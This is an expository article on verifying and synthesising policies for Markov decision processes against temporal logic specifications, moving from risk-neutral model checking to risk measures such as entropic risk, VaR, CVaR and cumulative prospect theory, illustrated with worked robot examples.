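# Formal verification of risk-sensitive policies for Markov decision processes against temporal logic specifications

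## Markov decision processes and temporal logic specifications

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that makes decisions under uncertainty. At each step, the agent takes an action available in its current state and moves to a next state at random, with probabilities given by the model. Formal verification establishes by computation that such a model meets a precisely stated requirement. The requirement is usually written in temporal logic, which can express statements about whole runs, such as "never crash and eventually reach the goal". For an MDP, the same computation can also produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that meets the requirement.

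In the standard, risk-neutral theory, a requirement limits a probability or an average. For example, a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.9, or keep its average energy use within a limit. A risk-sensitive requirement concerns the distribution of outcomes and gives rare, bad outcomes more weight than an average does. Requirements on probabilities and averages lead to linear programs, which can be solved efficiently and exactly. Many risk-sensitive objectives lead to non-convex problems, where a solver can stop at a policy that is the best only among similar policies. Starting from the risk-neutral theory, researchers applied convex-concave programming to such problems from 2018, and later developed algorithms that bound the distance to the true optimum.

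### States, actions and policies

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021), a survey built around the software tool PRISM, defines an MDP as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a labelling. Every state has at least one available action, but not necessarily all of them. The transition function gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and available action. The labelling assigns to each state the atomic propositions that hold there, which are yes-or-no facts such as "goal" or "hazard". Specifications refer to states only through these propositions. The distribution over next states depends only on the current state and action, so a modeller who wants an earlier event to affect the dynamics has to include it in the state.

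Take a robot at a junction. It can drive straight to its goal, or go to a charger first and continue from there.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| junction | direct | goal 0.90, crash 0.10 |
| junction | charge | charger 0.95, crash 0.05 |
| charger | continue | goal 0.96, crash 0.04 |

From the goal and from the crash the robot goes nowhere else; both states loop back to themselves with probability 1.

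A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary, is in general a function from the history so far to a probability distribution over the available actions. A randomised policy may spread probability over several actions, and is called deterministic if it always assigns probability 1 to a single action. A history-dependent policy may use both the current state and the path that led there, and is called memoryless if it depends only on the current state. Many history-dependent policies need only finite memory. Such a policy keeps one of finitely many modes, updates it at each step, and chooses an action based on the state and the mode.

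Once a policy is in place no choices remain, and the MDP turns into a Markov chain, a process that moves by chance alone. For a memoryless policy π, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, write the chain's probability of moving from s to s′ as

P^π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a),

and the probability of a finite path is the product of these numbers along it. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the junction, the induced chain moves from there to the goal with probability 0.45, to the charger with 0.475 and to the crash with 0.075. A finite-memory policy also induces a chain, whose states are pairs of an MDP state and a memory mode. The step from MDP to chain is essential, because "how likely is a crash?" has no answer until someone fixes a policy.

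### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has formulas that are true or false of a single infinite run. The building blocks are the labels, the connectives "not" and "and", and two temporal operators. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard semantics, in which a run counts as a sequence of label sets:

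- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds of the run from its second position on.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") holds if φ₂ holds from some position k on, and φ₁ holds from every position before k.

The other two common operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ, meaning φ never fails. "Until" is stricter here than in everyday English because φ₂ must hold at some point. PRISM's current manual also describes a "weak until", which a run also satisfies if φ₁ holds forever.

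Nesting the operators expresses most of the properties engineers want to specify. G F a means that a holds infinitely often, as in a surveillance task. F G a means that a holds permanently from some time on, and G (request → F reply) means that a reply follows every request. Step bounds are also common. For example, F≤10 goal holds if the robot reaches the goal within ten steps.

The runs of an MDP are random, so probabilistic temporal logic bounds the probability that a formula holds. For example, P<0.05 [ F crash ] means that the probability of a crash is below 5%, and P≥0.9 [ ¬crash U goal ] means that the probability of reaching the goal without a crash is at least 0.9. A similar operator, R, bounds an expected reward or cost, such as the expected number of steps or energy use.

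For the robot, "reach the goal without a crash" is the formula ¬crash U goal. The direct route satisfies it with probability 0.90 and the charger route with probability 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912. "Visit the charger first, then reach the goal" is F (charger ∧ F goal). The direct route satisfies this formula with probability 0 and the charger route again with probability 0.912. Inspection is enough to find these probabilities, but a model with a million states needs a general procedure.

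### From a formula to a reachability problem

An LTL formula is evaluated over a complete infinite run, while an algorithm for MDPs works state by state. A finite automaton lets the algorithm handle the formula by reading the run's labels one step at a time and storing in its own state as much of the past as the formula requires.

The standard choice is a deterministic Rabin automaton. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) defines its acceptance condition by a list of pairs (B, G) of sets of automaton states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits states in B only finitely often and some state in G infinitely often. "Deterministic" means that each history leads to exactly one automaton state. In a nondeterministic automaton, the correct transition can depend on how the run continues,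 and a policy cannot in general choose it using only the past. Kalagarla and colleagues use a newer alternative, the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which restricts nondeterministic choices to one kind of jump. Its acceptance condition is simpler because a run only has to visit a single accepting set infinitely often.

The next step is to construct the product of the MDP and the automaton. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state, and its actions and transition probabilities come from the MDP. Whenever the MDP moves to s′, the automaton reads the labels of s′ and updates its own state. Each product state therefore records the run's progress on the formula as well as the MDP state.

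For "visit the charger first", the automaton needs one bit to record whether the robot has been at the charger. (A textbook automaton would add a "finished" state, but the goal label already shows that.) The bit starts at 0 and switches to 1 at the charger. In the product, the goal splits into two states. The direct route leads to (goal, 0) with probability 0.90, and the charger route leads to (goal, 1) with probability 0.912. In the original MDP, both routes led to the same goal state, so no algorithm could distinguish the two arrivals by state alone.

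The theory uses end components to decide which infinite runs of the product are accepting. An end component is a set of states, with a choice of actions in each, that some policy can stay inside forever and within which every state can reach every other. Under any policy, a run of a finite MDP ends up inside some end component with probability 1, so the states it visits infinitely often there determine whether it meets the acceptance condition. Velasquez and colleagues call a maximal end component accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from B and at least one from G. A graph search can find the relevant components. For each pair, it deletes the states in B, computes the maximal end components of what remains, and keeps those that contain a state in G. Once the run is inside one of these, a policy that keeps using all the component's actions visits every state in it infinitely often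 with probability 1, so the formula holds.

The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. In the robot's product, each copy of the goal and of the crash is an end component by itself, and (goal, 1) is the only accepting one. The maximum probability of reaching it from the junction is 0.912.

The automaton's state also serves as the memory of the resulting policy. A memoryless deterministic policy on the product is always enough, and it becomes a deterministic policy with finite memory on the original MDP. In the robot's case the policy never uses the memory bit, since the only decision comes before the charger. Memory matters if the charger instead stands at the end of a cul-de-sac from which the robot always returns safely to the junction. A deterministic memoryless policy then succeeds with probability 0, because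 the robot either never charges or drives back and forth until it crashes. A memoryless policy that chooses randomly at the junction succeeds with probability at most about 0.571, which it reaches by choosing the charger about 82% of the time. With one bit of memory the robot charges once, then drives direct, and succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

A finite-memory policy can maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula, but finite memory may not be enough when the formula is combined with another objective. Chen and colleagues study robots that must visit a target infinitely often while maximising reward per unit of cost. In this problem, there may be no optimal finite-memory policy, and an optimal policy with unlimited memory visits the target less and less often over time. They therefore accept a stationary policy within a chosen ε of the optimum.

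### Solving the reachability problem

Let x(s) be the maximum probability of reaching the target set from state s. For target states x(s) = 1, and for states from which no policy can reach the target x(s) = 0. For all others the Bellman equation holds:

x(s) = maxₐ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′).

The value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is the average value of the states it leads to. Fixing a policy removes the maximum over actions and, as *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) points out, leaves a system of linear equations.

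For the robot's first specification, x(charger) = 0.96 and x(junction) = max(0.90, 0.95 × 0.96) = 0.912. Choosing randomly at the junction cannot improve on this. If the robot takes the direct route with probability λ, it succeeds with probability 0.90λ + 0.912(1 − λ), which is linear in λ and therefore greatest at an endpoint, here λ = 0. This linearity is the basic reason deterministic policies are good enough for a single probability or expectation.

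The Bellman equation can have more than one solution, and the smallest gives the true values. If the robot could also wait at the junction, the equation there would be x = max(0.90, 0.912, x), which every number from 0.912 upwards satisfies. The true value would still be 0.912, because waiting forever does not reach the goal. Loops of this kind are also end components, and algorithms have to account for them.

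Linear programming replaces the maximum with one inequality per action. The program minimises the sum of all x(s), subject to x(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′) for every state s outside the target and every action a available in s, x(s) = 1 on the target, and x(s) ≥ 0 everywhere. For the robot, the constraints are x(junction) ≥ 0.90, x(junction) ≥ 0.95 · x(charger) and x(charger) ≥ 0.96, and the solution is again x(junction) = 0.912 and x(charger) = 0.96.

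Value iteration starts with 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. After k rounds, x(s) is the maximum probability of reaching the target within k steps. The junction has the value 0.90 after one round, because the charger still counted as 0 and the direct route was best. After two rounds it has 0.912, and the charger route is best from then on. In models with loops, the values rise towards the limit without reaching it, so the program has to stop at some tolerance, which can introduce numerical errors. Policy iteration, another method, evaluates one policy exactly, improves it where a better action exists, and repeats.

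*The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges et al., 2026) reports that most entrants in tool competitions rely on variants of value iteration. It describes value iteration as a sensible default, especially the "optimistic" variant that also checks an upper bound, but finds that other algorithms work better in particular settings.

According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the running time of the whole procedure is polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because the automaton can be doubly exponential in size. Formulas without nested temporal operators, such as F goal, need no automaton, and the running time is linear in the length of the formula. In practice, the size of the MDP is often a problem too, since each variable in the model multiplies the number of states.

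### Some policy or every policy

Verification checks whether a model satisfies a specification, and synthesis uses the same methods to find a policy that satisfies it. By the convention that the PRISM manual follows, an MDP satisfies P<0.09 [ F crash ] only if the crash probability is below 0.09 under every policy, whereas synthesis needs only one policy that meets the bound.

The robot crashes with probability 0.10 on the direct route and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088 via the charger, and every other policy falls between these values. Every policy passes under a limit of 0.11, only some pass under 0.09, and none pass under 0.05. In the second case, P<0.09 [ F crash ] is false because the direct route exceeds the limit, and P≥0.09 [ F crash ] is also false because the charger route stays below it. A failed verification therefore does not rule out a policy that meets the limit.

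The maximum probability of satisfying a formula determines whether an upper bound holds for every policy, and the minimum determines whether a lower bound does. The minimum needs no separate theory, since it equals one minus the maximum for the negated formula. The guarantee should cover every policy if the choices in the model stand for an unknown scheduler or an adversary, but one good policy is enough if they are the designer's own decisions.

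The simplest check is on a given policy, such as one produced by a learning algorithm. The policy induces a Markov chain, and the model checker computes the probability that the chain satisfies the specification, without quantifying over policies. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) shows why even an optimal policy is worth checking. Its example is a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The best policy for winning succeeds with probability 0.6314. Under this policy, the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.7726, while a policy aimed at picking the cherries achieves 0.9121. Proving that a policy is optimal for winning therefore does not establish how well it performs on the cherries or on any other property left unspecified.

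### Current tools

PRISM and Storm are the open-source model checkers mentioned most often in this literature. Both accept a model in PRISM's description language, build the state space, and compute minimum or maximum probabilities and expected rewards, along with a policy that attains them. PRISM 4.9 was released in August 2025 and 4.10 in January 2026. Version 4.11, released in October 2026, adds linear programming for MDPs to the explicit-state engine. It also adds discounted rewards and the export of a strategy together with the model it induces. The May release note for Storm 1.13.0 (Storm, 2026) lists step-bounded checking of interval models, in which the modeller gives a range for each transition probability instead of a number.

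The board game shows how much results can depend on those probabilities. Its full version has about 22,500 states, and with a fair die the best winning probability is 0.6314. When Volk and colleagues let each die probability vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the winning probability ranged from 0.4315 to 0.7961, depending on whether the variation worked against the players or for them. They note that this variation matters far more than how well the players choose. Risk-neutral model checking gives exact results for a given model, but any errors in the model's probabilities carry over into those results.

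### What a probability leaves out

A satisfaction probability is the probability that a run satisfies the formula, so it treats all failures alike. By this measure, the robot's charger route (0.912) is better than the direct route (0.90) because the robot crashes in 8.8% of runs instead of 10%. Suppose a crash costs 10 in repairs on the direct route and 1,000 on the charger route, which runs along a staircase. Most people would then choose the direct route, but the satisfaction probabilities don't account for the difference in repair costs.

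Expected cost fixes this fault, since it is 1 for the direct route and 88 for the charger route. But a certain cost of 10 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000 have the same mean, so the R operator cannot distinguish them, even for a user who can absorb the first loss but not the second. In PRISM, the expected reward until reaching the goal is infinite whenever the probability of reaching it is below 1, so this robot's expected time to the goal is infinite on both routes.

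Existing tools can compute part of the cost distribution when the formula includes a budget. Volk and colleagues compute the maximum probability of winning the board game within k rounds, for every k up to 40, and plot the results as a curve. Each point is a separate optimisation and may belong to a different policy, so there may be no single policy that achieves the whole curve. Policies for such queries also need to track how much of the budget they have used, which enlarges the state space. The user still has to decide which part of the curve matters. A risk measure makes that decision explicit by reducing the whole cost distribution to a single number, which need not be the average.

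## Measures of risk for sequential decisions, 1972 to 2013

Suppose a planner must choose between a policy that costs 10 in every run and one that costs 150 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. The second policy, the gamble, has the lower mean cost, 7.5, so a risk-neutral planner picks it. Between 1972 and 2013, researchers applied several other measures to MDPs. These measures rank the two policies differently, and some are much easier to optimise than others. Costs are positive numbers that the planner wants to keep small; works that maximise rewards reverse the signs.

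### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson opened the field in 1972 with *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2024), in *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria*, credit that paper with the name of the whole subject and note that many authors still use "risk-sensitive" for its criterion alone. The criterion replaces the mean with a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the planner finds exactly as good or bad as the gamble. Under exponential utility, the certainty equivalent of a random cost X is the entropic risk

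ρ_γ(X) = (1/γ) · ln E[e^(γX)], with γ > 0.

The exponential magnifies high costs before the expectation averages them, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of cost. For the gamble at γ = 0.05, e^(7.5) is about 1,808, so the expectation of the exponential is 0.95 + 0.05 × 1,808 ≈ 91.4 and the entropic risk is about 90.3. A planner with this parameter would accept a certain cost of up to 90.3 to avoid a gamble with a mean of 7.5, so it prefers the certain cost of 10. Below a γ of about 0.0039, it prefers the gamble.

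For small γ, the entropic risk is close to the mean plus γ/2 times the variance, which connects it to the trade-off between mean and variance that Markowitz proposed for finance in 1952. The gamble's variance is about 1,069. At γ = 0.001, the approximation gives 8.03 and the exact value is 8.06. At γ = 0.05, the approximation gives 34.2 instead of 90.3, because a rare, very high cost affects the higher moments far more than the variance.

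The parameter also depends on the unit of cost. If the costs above are in euros and someone converts them to cents but leaves γ at 0.05, the entropic risk of the gamble rises from 90.3 to about 149.4 euros. A specification that limits entropic risk must therefore state the unit along with γ.

Exponential utility has constant risk sensitivity, which means that adding the same sure cost to both options never changes the choice. This makes it convenient for sequential problems. Since e^(γ(c₁ + c₂)) = e^(γc₁) · e^(γc₂), the cost already spent multiplies the value of every possible continuation by the same factor, and the planner can ignore it. The Bellman equation keeps its form, with a product in place of a sum:

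W(s) = minₐ e^(γ·c(s,a)) · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′).

Howard and Matheson used value iteration for processes of finite duration and developed a policy iteration procedure for the infinite case.

The exponential can make the value infinite even if the mean is finite. A robot that retries a step at a cost of 1 and fails each time with probability 0.9 needs nine retries on average, but the expectation of e^(γX) is finite only if 0.9 · e^γ < 1, which requires γ to be below about 0.105. Discounting can make the best action in a given state depend on the time. If a discount factor β multiplies the costs k steps ahead by β^k, the planner treats those costs as if the risk parameter were γβ^k, so it becomes less cautious as time passes. Jaquette, in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976), showed that optimal policies exist under exponential utility but need not be stationary over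 an infinite horizon.

### Percentiles and value-at-risk

An engineer may find a probability easier to specify than a risk parameter. A percentile criterion requires the outcome to meet a target with at least a given probability. Filar, Krass and Ross studied this criterion in 1995 for the long-run average reward of an MDP. Inside each end component, some policy attains the component's best average with probability 1. The maximum probability of meeting the target is therefore the maximum probability of reaching an end component whose best average meets it. The problem thus reduces to reaching suitable end components, as it does for LTL formulas.

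For a cost X, the corresponding risk measure is value-at-risk (VaR), the smallest number that X stays at or below with probability at least α:

VaR_α(X) = min { x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ α }.

The gamble loses nothing in 95% of runs, so its 90% quantile is 0 and VaR at that level ranks it above the certain loss of 10. The quantile would still be 0 if the possible loss were 150,000 instead of 150. At any level above 95%, the quantile would be the full loss.

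The VaR of several risks combined can also exceed the sum of their individual VaRs. Take three independent copies of the gamble. Each has a 90% quantile of 0, but at least one of them produces a loss with probability 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143, so the 90% quantile of the total is 150. A fleet operator who checks each robot separately would therefore find zero risk, although the VaR of the whole fleet is 150.

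### Conditional value-at-risk and coherence

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. The worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes consists of the 5% of runs that cost 150 and another 5% that cost nothing, so CVaR is 75 and the planner prefers the certain cost. The same holds for any worst fraction below 75%. Some works call the worst tenth level 0.1, and others call it level 0.9.

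For continuous distributions, CVaR is the expected cost given that the cost is at least VaR, and textbooks often describe it this way. The description can fail for a finite MDP, which often puts a large probability on a single cost. The gamble always costs at least its VaR of 0, so the conditional expectation is the mean, 7.5. A definition for MDPs must be able to count only part of the runs that share a cost.

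The formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced in 2000 does this, and it also turns CVaR into a minimisation. For the worst fraction q,

CVaR(X) = min_η { η + (1/q) · E[max(X − η, 0)] }.

For the gamble with q = 0.1, the expression in brackets equals 75 + 0.5η for η between 0 and 150 and is larger outside that range. Its minimum is 75, at η = 0, and the VaR is also 0. In an MDP, once η is fixed, the problem is to minimise an expectation. This expectation depends on the total cost of the run, so the algorithm includes the cost so far in the state and then searches over η. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* uses the same kind of extension for certainty equivalents under general utility functions. The exponential criterion does not need this larger state space.

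The difference between VaR and CVaR also appears in their axioms. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, set these out for costs:

- Monotonicity: if X never costs more than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a sure cost m adds exactly m to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a non-negative factor multiplies the risk by the same factor.
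- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

They describe monotonicity and translation invariance as the consensus minimum for any risk measure. A measure with all four properties is coherent. VaR violates subadditivity, as the three gambles show. CVaR satisfies it. The CVaR of the three gambles together is about 161, below 3 × 75 = 225. Entropic risk is convex, so it rewards diversification, but the conversion from euros to cents shows that it is not positively homogeneous.

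Both VaR and CVaR belong to the class of distortion risk measures. For a non-negative cost, such a measure has the form

ρ_g(X) = ∫₀^∞ g(P(X > x)) dx,

where g is an increasing function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. For the gamble this equals 150 · g(0.05). CVaR over the worst tenth uses g(u) = min(10u, 1), which raises the 5% chance of loss to 50%. VaR at the 90% level uses a step function that treats any chance up to 10% as zero. A distortion risk measure is subadditive exactly when g is concave, and the step function is not. Every proper coherent measure that meets a mild continuity condition is also a worst-case expected cost over a set of alternative probability distributions, which allows a planner to read CVaR as protection against errors in the model.

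### Static and nested risk

All these measures can apply to the total cost of a run, which makes them static. They can also apply at every step to the immediate cost plus the risk of what follows, which makes them nested. Bäuerle and Glauner define the nested value by working backwards from the last step N:

V_N = c_N,  V_n = ρ(c_n + V_(n+1)).

When ρ is the expectation, this is the ordinary recursion for expected cost, and its value equals the static one. For most other measures, the two values differ.

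Suppose each of two independent steps has cost 1 with probability 0.1 and cost 0 otherwise. The total is 2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.81. The worst tenth of runs consists of the 1% with total 2 and another 9% with total 1, so static CVaR is (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 1.1. Nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the second step. The worst tenth of that step's outcomes all have cost 1, so its CVaR is 1 whatever happened in the first step. Adding this 1 to the first step's cost gives 2 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. The worst tenth of these values are all 2, so nested CVaR is 2, the highest possible total, which occurs in only 1% of runs.

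The gap widens as the number of steps grows:

| Measure | Two steps, static | Two steps, nested | Ten steps, static | Ten steps, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| VaR, 90% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 1.1 | 2 | 2.85 | 10 |

Over ten steps, nested CVaR overstates the risk, since it equals a total that occurs once in ten billion runs. Nested VaR understates it. It stays at 0 for any number of steps because the chance of a loss at each step is just small enough to ignore, although about 65% of ten-step runs include at least one loss. Entropic risk is the same whether it is nested or applied to the total, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials.

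Ruszczyński developed the standard theory of nested risk measures for MDPs in 2010. According to Lin's summary in *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2013), Ruszczyński's theory gives a dynamic programming equation when the one-step measures are coherent and each depends on the history only through the current state. Bäuerle and Glauner extend this approach to unbounded costs. They prove that optimal policies need only the current state and the time, and that an optimal policy can be stationary when the horizon is infinite, costs are discounted and the measure is coherent. The main computational advantage of nesting is that the state does not need to include a running total of costs.

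### Time consistency

Nested measures are also time-consistent, which rules out one kind of regret. Suppose two policies have the same costs up to some later time, and from then on the first is at least as risky as the second in every situation that can arise. A time-consistent measure then also rates the first policy at least as risky at the outset.

Static CVaR violates this condition. Suppose a robot faces the choice between the certain 10 and the gamble in only one run out of ten, and incurs no cost in the others. At the start, planning to take the certain cost gives a CVaR of 10 over the worst tenth of runs. Planning to gamble gives a total cost of 150 with probability 0.005, so the CVaR is 0.75/0.1 = 7.5, and the robot plans to gamble. If the choice arises, the robot recalculates, and the CVaR is now 75 for the gamble and 10 for the certain cost. It switches to the certain cost, although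 it has learned nothing new about either option. With nested CVaR, the robot plans to take the certain cost from the start, because it evaluates the later choice the same way in advance as when the choice arises.

How much this matters depends on whether the robot recomputes its policy during a run. If it follows one policy to the end, the static value correctly describes the worst tenth of whole runs, and the later disagreement doesn't affect what the robot does. If it recomputes the policy, the static value calculated at the start describes a plan that the robot may not carry out. Nested values remain valid after replanning, but they are hard to interpret. A limit of 2.85 on static CVaR over ten steps limits the average over the worst tenth of runs, while a nested value of 10 doesn't correspond to any fixed fraction of runs.

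### Cumulative prospect theory

Every coherent or convex measure is risk-averse in the sense that it rewards diversification. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes*, Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011) object that the same person may avoid risk in one situation and seek it in another, so they allow nested measures that need not be convex. The best-known model of such mixed behaviour is cumulative prospect theory (CPT; Tversky and Kahneman, 1992).

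Outcomes count only as gains or losses relative to a reference point, which may be the status quo, an expected result or a target.

The utility function is concave for gains and convex for losses, so each further euro matters less the further the outcome already is from the reference point. It is also steeper for losses, a property called loss aversion. With the reference point at 0, Tversky and Kahneman's version is

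u(x) = x^0.88 for x ≥ 0, and u(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for x < 0.

The probability weighting functions, one for gains and one for losses, exaggerate small probabilities and understate large ones:

w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61),

and w⁻ has the same form with 0.69 in place of 0.61. A 5% chance of a loss, for example, has a weight of about 11%.

CPT replaces the probabilities in the expectation with decision weights. The weight of a gain x is w⁺(P(X ≥ x)) − w⁺(P(X > x)), and the weight of a loss x is w⁻(P(X ≤ x)) − w⁻(P(X < x)). The CPT value is the sum, over all outcomes x, of u(x) times the decision weight of x. In general the weights do not add up to 1.

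The theory is "cumulative" because it distorts the probability of doing at least this well or badly, instead of the probability of each outcome separately. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, explain that the original 1979 theory had to be changed to respect stochastic dominance, the principle that a gamble with better outcomes at the same probabilities should rank higher. For example, splitting the 5% chance of losing 150 into five 1% chances of losing 150, 149, 148, 147 and 146 makes the gamble better. Weighting each outcome separately would make it look much worse, because the total weight of its losses would rise from 0.11 to 5 × 0.040 ≈ 0.20. Cumulative weighting keeps the total at 0.11.

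*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with a coupon for a bet. The safe bet wins 20 euros with probability 0.95. The risky bet requires an extra payment of 5 euros, after which it gains 50 euros with probability 0.51, changes nothing with probability 0.05 and loses 5 euros with probability 0.44. The risky bet has the higher mean, 23.3 euros compared with 19, but according to Brihaye and colleagues most people choose the safe bet.

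The safe bet also has the higher value under CPT. For the safe bet, u(20) ≈ 13.96 and w⁺(0.95) ≈ 0.793, so the value is about 11.07. For the risky bet, the gain contributes 31.27 × 0.426 ≈ 13.31 and the loss contributes −9.27 × 0.417 ≈ −3.86, which gives 9.45. Brihaye and colleagues print 10.19 for the risky bet, which is still below 11.07. Their figure follows from their pseudocode, which accumulates the losses from zero downwards, while their formula starts with the worst loss.

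Loss aversion mainly explains the choice in this example. Lowering the loss-aversion factor from 2.25 to 1 raises the value of the risky bet to about 11.60, above that of the safe one. Keeping the factor at 2.25 but using the true probabilities gives 13.26 for the safe bet and 11.87 for the risky one, so the safe bet still wins. Expected utility with a kink at zero therefore predicts the same choice, and the coupon alone is no evidence for probability weighting. The Allais paradox is better evidence, because most people presented with its pair of choices violate an axiom of expected utility theory, as Lin recounts. Lin also cites experiments by Onay and Öncüler that support the predictions of probability weighting.

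For the two policies at the start, with costs as losses from a reference point of 0, CPT gives −17.07 to the certain cost and −20.61 to the gamble. Converting the second value back into a sure cost gives about 12.4, which allows a comparison with the other measures:

| Measure | Certain cost | Gamble | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 7.5 | gamble |
| VaR, 90% | 10 | 0 | gamble |
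| CPT, as a sure cost | 10 | 12.4 | certain cost |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 10 | 75 | certain cost |
| Entropic risk, γ = 0.05 | 10 | 90.3 | certain cost |

### Dynamic programming without convexity

CPT lacks two properties that Ruszczyński's theory requires. It is not convex, because of its weighting functions, and it is not translation invariant, because a sure cost added to every outcome can turn gains into losses. Lin, in a thesis supervised by Steven Marcus, asks which properties dynamic programming needs. For a finite horizon, he proves the dynamic programming equation for nested measures that are only monotone and positively homogeneous, given continuity and compactness conditions. He shows that a one-step CPT measure with linear utility qualifies, and he also treats discounted and transient problems.

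The proof depends on monotonicity. If one continuation is at least as good as another in every next state, switching to it cannot lower the value of the current state. The planner can therefore optimise backwards, one step at a time, even if the measure is not convex.

The resulting policies can be randomised. Lin's example is a person who chooses each year between a normal job and founding a company. The job moves a poor or middle-income person up one level with certainty. The company makes that person super-rich with probability 0.001 and otherwise leaves them poor. Under the optimal policy, a poor person chooses the company with probability 0.92 when two years remain and 0.85 when one year remains. A risk-neutral planner never needs to randomise in this way, but probability weighting makes the value non-linear in the mixing probability, so a mixture can have a higher value than either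 pure choice.

Lin's equation solves the nested problem, in which the weighting functions apply again at every step. Tversky and Kahneman's theory describes a person who looks at a gamble as a whole, which is closer to the static version. Brihaye and colleagues adopt the static version, for which computing optimal policies is a non-convex problem.

### Describing people or prescribing choices

Lin argues for CPT as a way to predict what people will do, since expected value contradicts much of the evidence about their choices. He intends it for systems that involve people, such as medical decisions and consumer behaviour. A planner might also use CPT to choose for a person what that person would have chosen. Brihaye and colleagues add that CPT has axioms too, although researchers derived them later from the experiments, while entropic risk began with its axioms and has fewer empirical studies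 supporting it.

The argument for normative axioms is that they rule out certain mistakes. Subadditivity prevents the fleet operator from overlooking a risk by checking robots separately, and translation invariance makes the ranking independent of the point from which costs are measured. CPT lacks these protections, and its ranking can change with the reference point. Suppose the operator must choose between a certain cost of 75 and a coin flip between a cost of 150 and nothing. If the reference point is zero cost, both options are losses with CPT values of −100.5 and −84.0, so CPT ranks the coin flip higher. If the operator has already budgeted 150 and counts whatever is left over as a gain, the payments and probabilities are the same, but the values become 44.7 and 34.6, and CPT ranks the certain cost higher.

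This reversal is a strength in a description of people, who do respond to framing, but a serious defect in a safety requirement, because whoever sets the reference point can change which policy passes. CVaR is a better choice for limiting harm. CPT is better for modelling a passenger or operator whose reactions affect the outcome, if its parameters fit that person. Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values come from experiments with other people and other stakes.

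### A single yes-or-no specification

For the most common kind of temporal logic requirement, the choice among these measures may not affect which policy is optimal. A run either satisfies the formula or does not. Let the cost be 0 if it does and 1 if it does not, and let p be the probability of satisfying the formula under a given policy. The distribution of the cost then depends only on p, and so does each static measure above, because it depends only on that distribution. If a measure improves strictly as p increases, it ranks policies exactly as p does, so a policy that maximises p is also optimal under that measure.

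Entropic risk is (1/γ) · ln(p + (1 − p) · e^γ), which falls strictly as p rises. Static CPT also improves strictly as p rises, for any reference point, because its weighting functions are increasing. CVaR over the worst tenth is min(10 · (1 − p), 1), which equals 1 for every policy that fails in more than 10% of runs but otherwise ranks policies by p. VaR at the 90% level is 0 if p ≥ 0.9 and 1 otherwise.

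A limit on static risk is therefore equivalent to a limit on the probability of failure. Requiring CVaR over the worst tenth to be at most 0.5 means requiring a failure probability of at most 0.05. Requiring the 90% VaR to be 0 is the same as the ordinary specification P≥0.9 [ φ ], which existing model checkers handle. The same holds for a conjunction of many requirements, as long as each run either passes or fails as a whole.

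A static measure can change which policy is chosen only if there are at least three possible outcomes. The two policies at the start of this comparison have three possible costs, 0, 10 and 150, and the measures rank the policies differently. In temporal logic, there are more than two outcomes when different failures have different costs, when time or energy matters, or when a run can satisfy some requirements and not others.

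Nesting can change the choice even with a single yes-or-no specification, because a nested value also depends on when the uncertainty resolves. The robot in the earlier example reaches its goal with probability 0.90 on the direct route and 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912 via the charger. If success is worth 1 and utility is linear, the static CPT values are w⁺(0.90) ≈ 0.712 and w⁺(0.912) ≈ 0.728, so the charger route is preferred. Its nested value is only w⁺(0.95) · w⁺(0.96) ≈ 0.647, because the weighting function underweights the likely success twice. The direct route is then preferred, although it fails more often.

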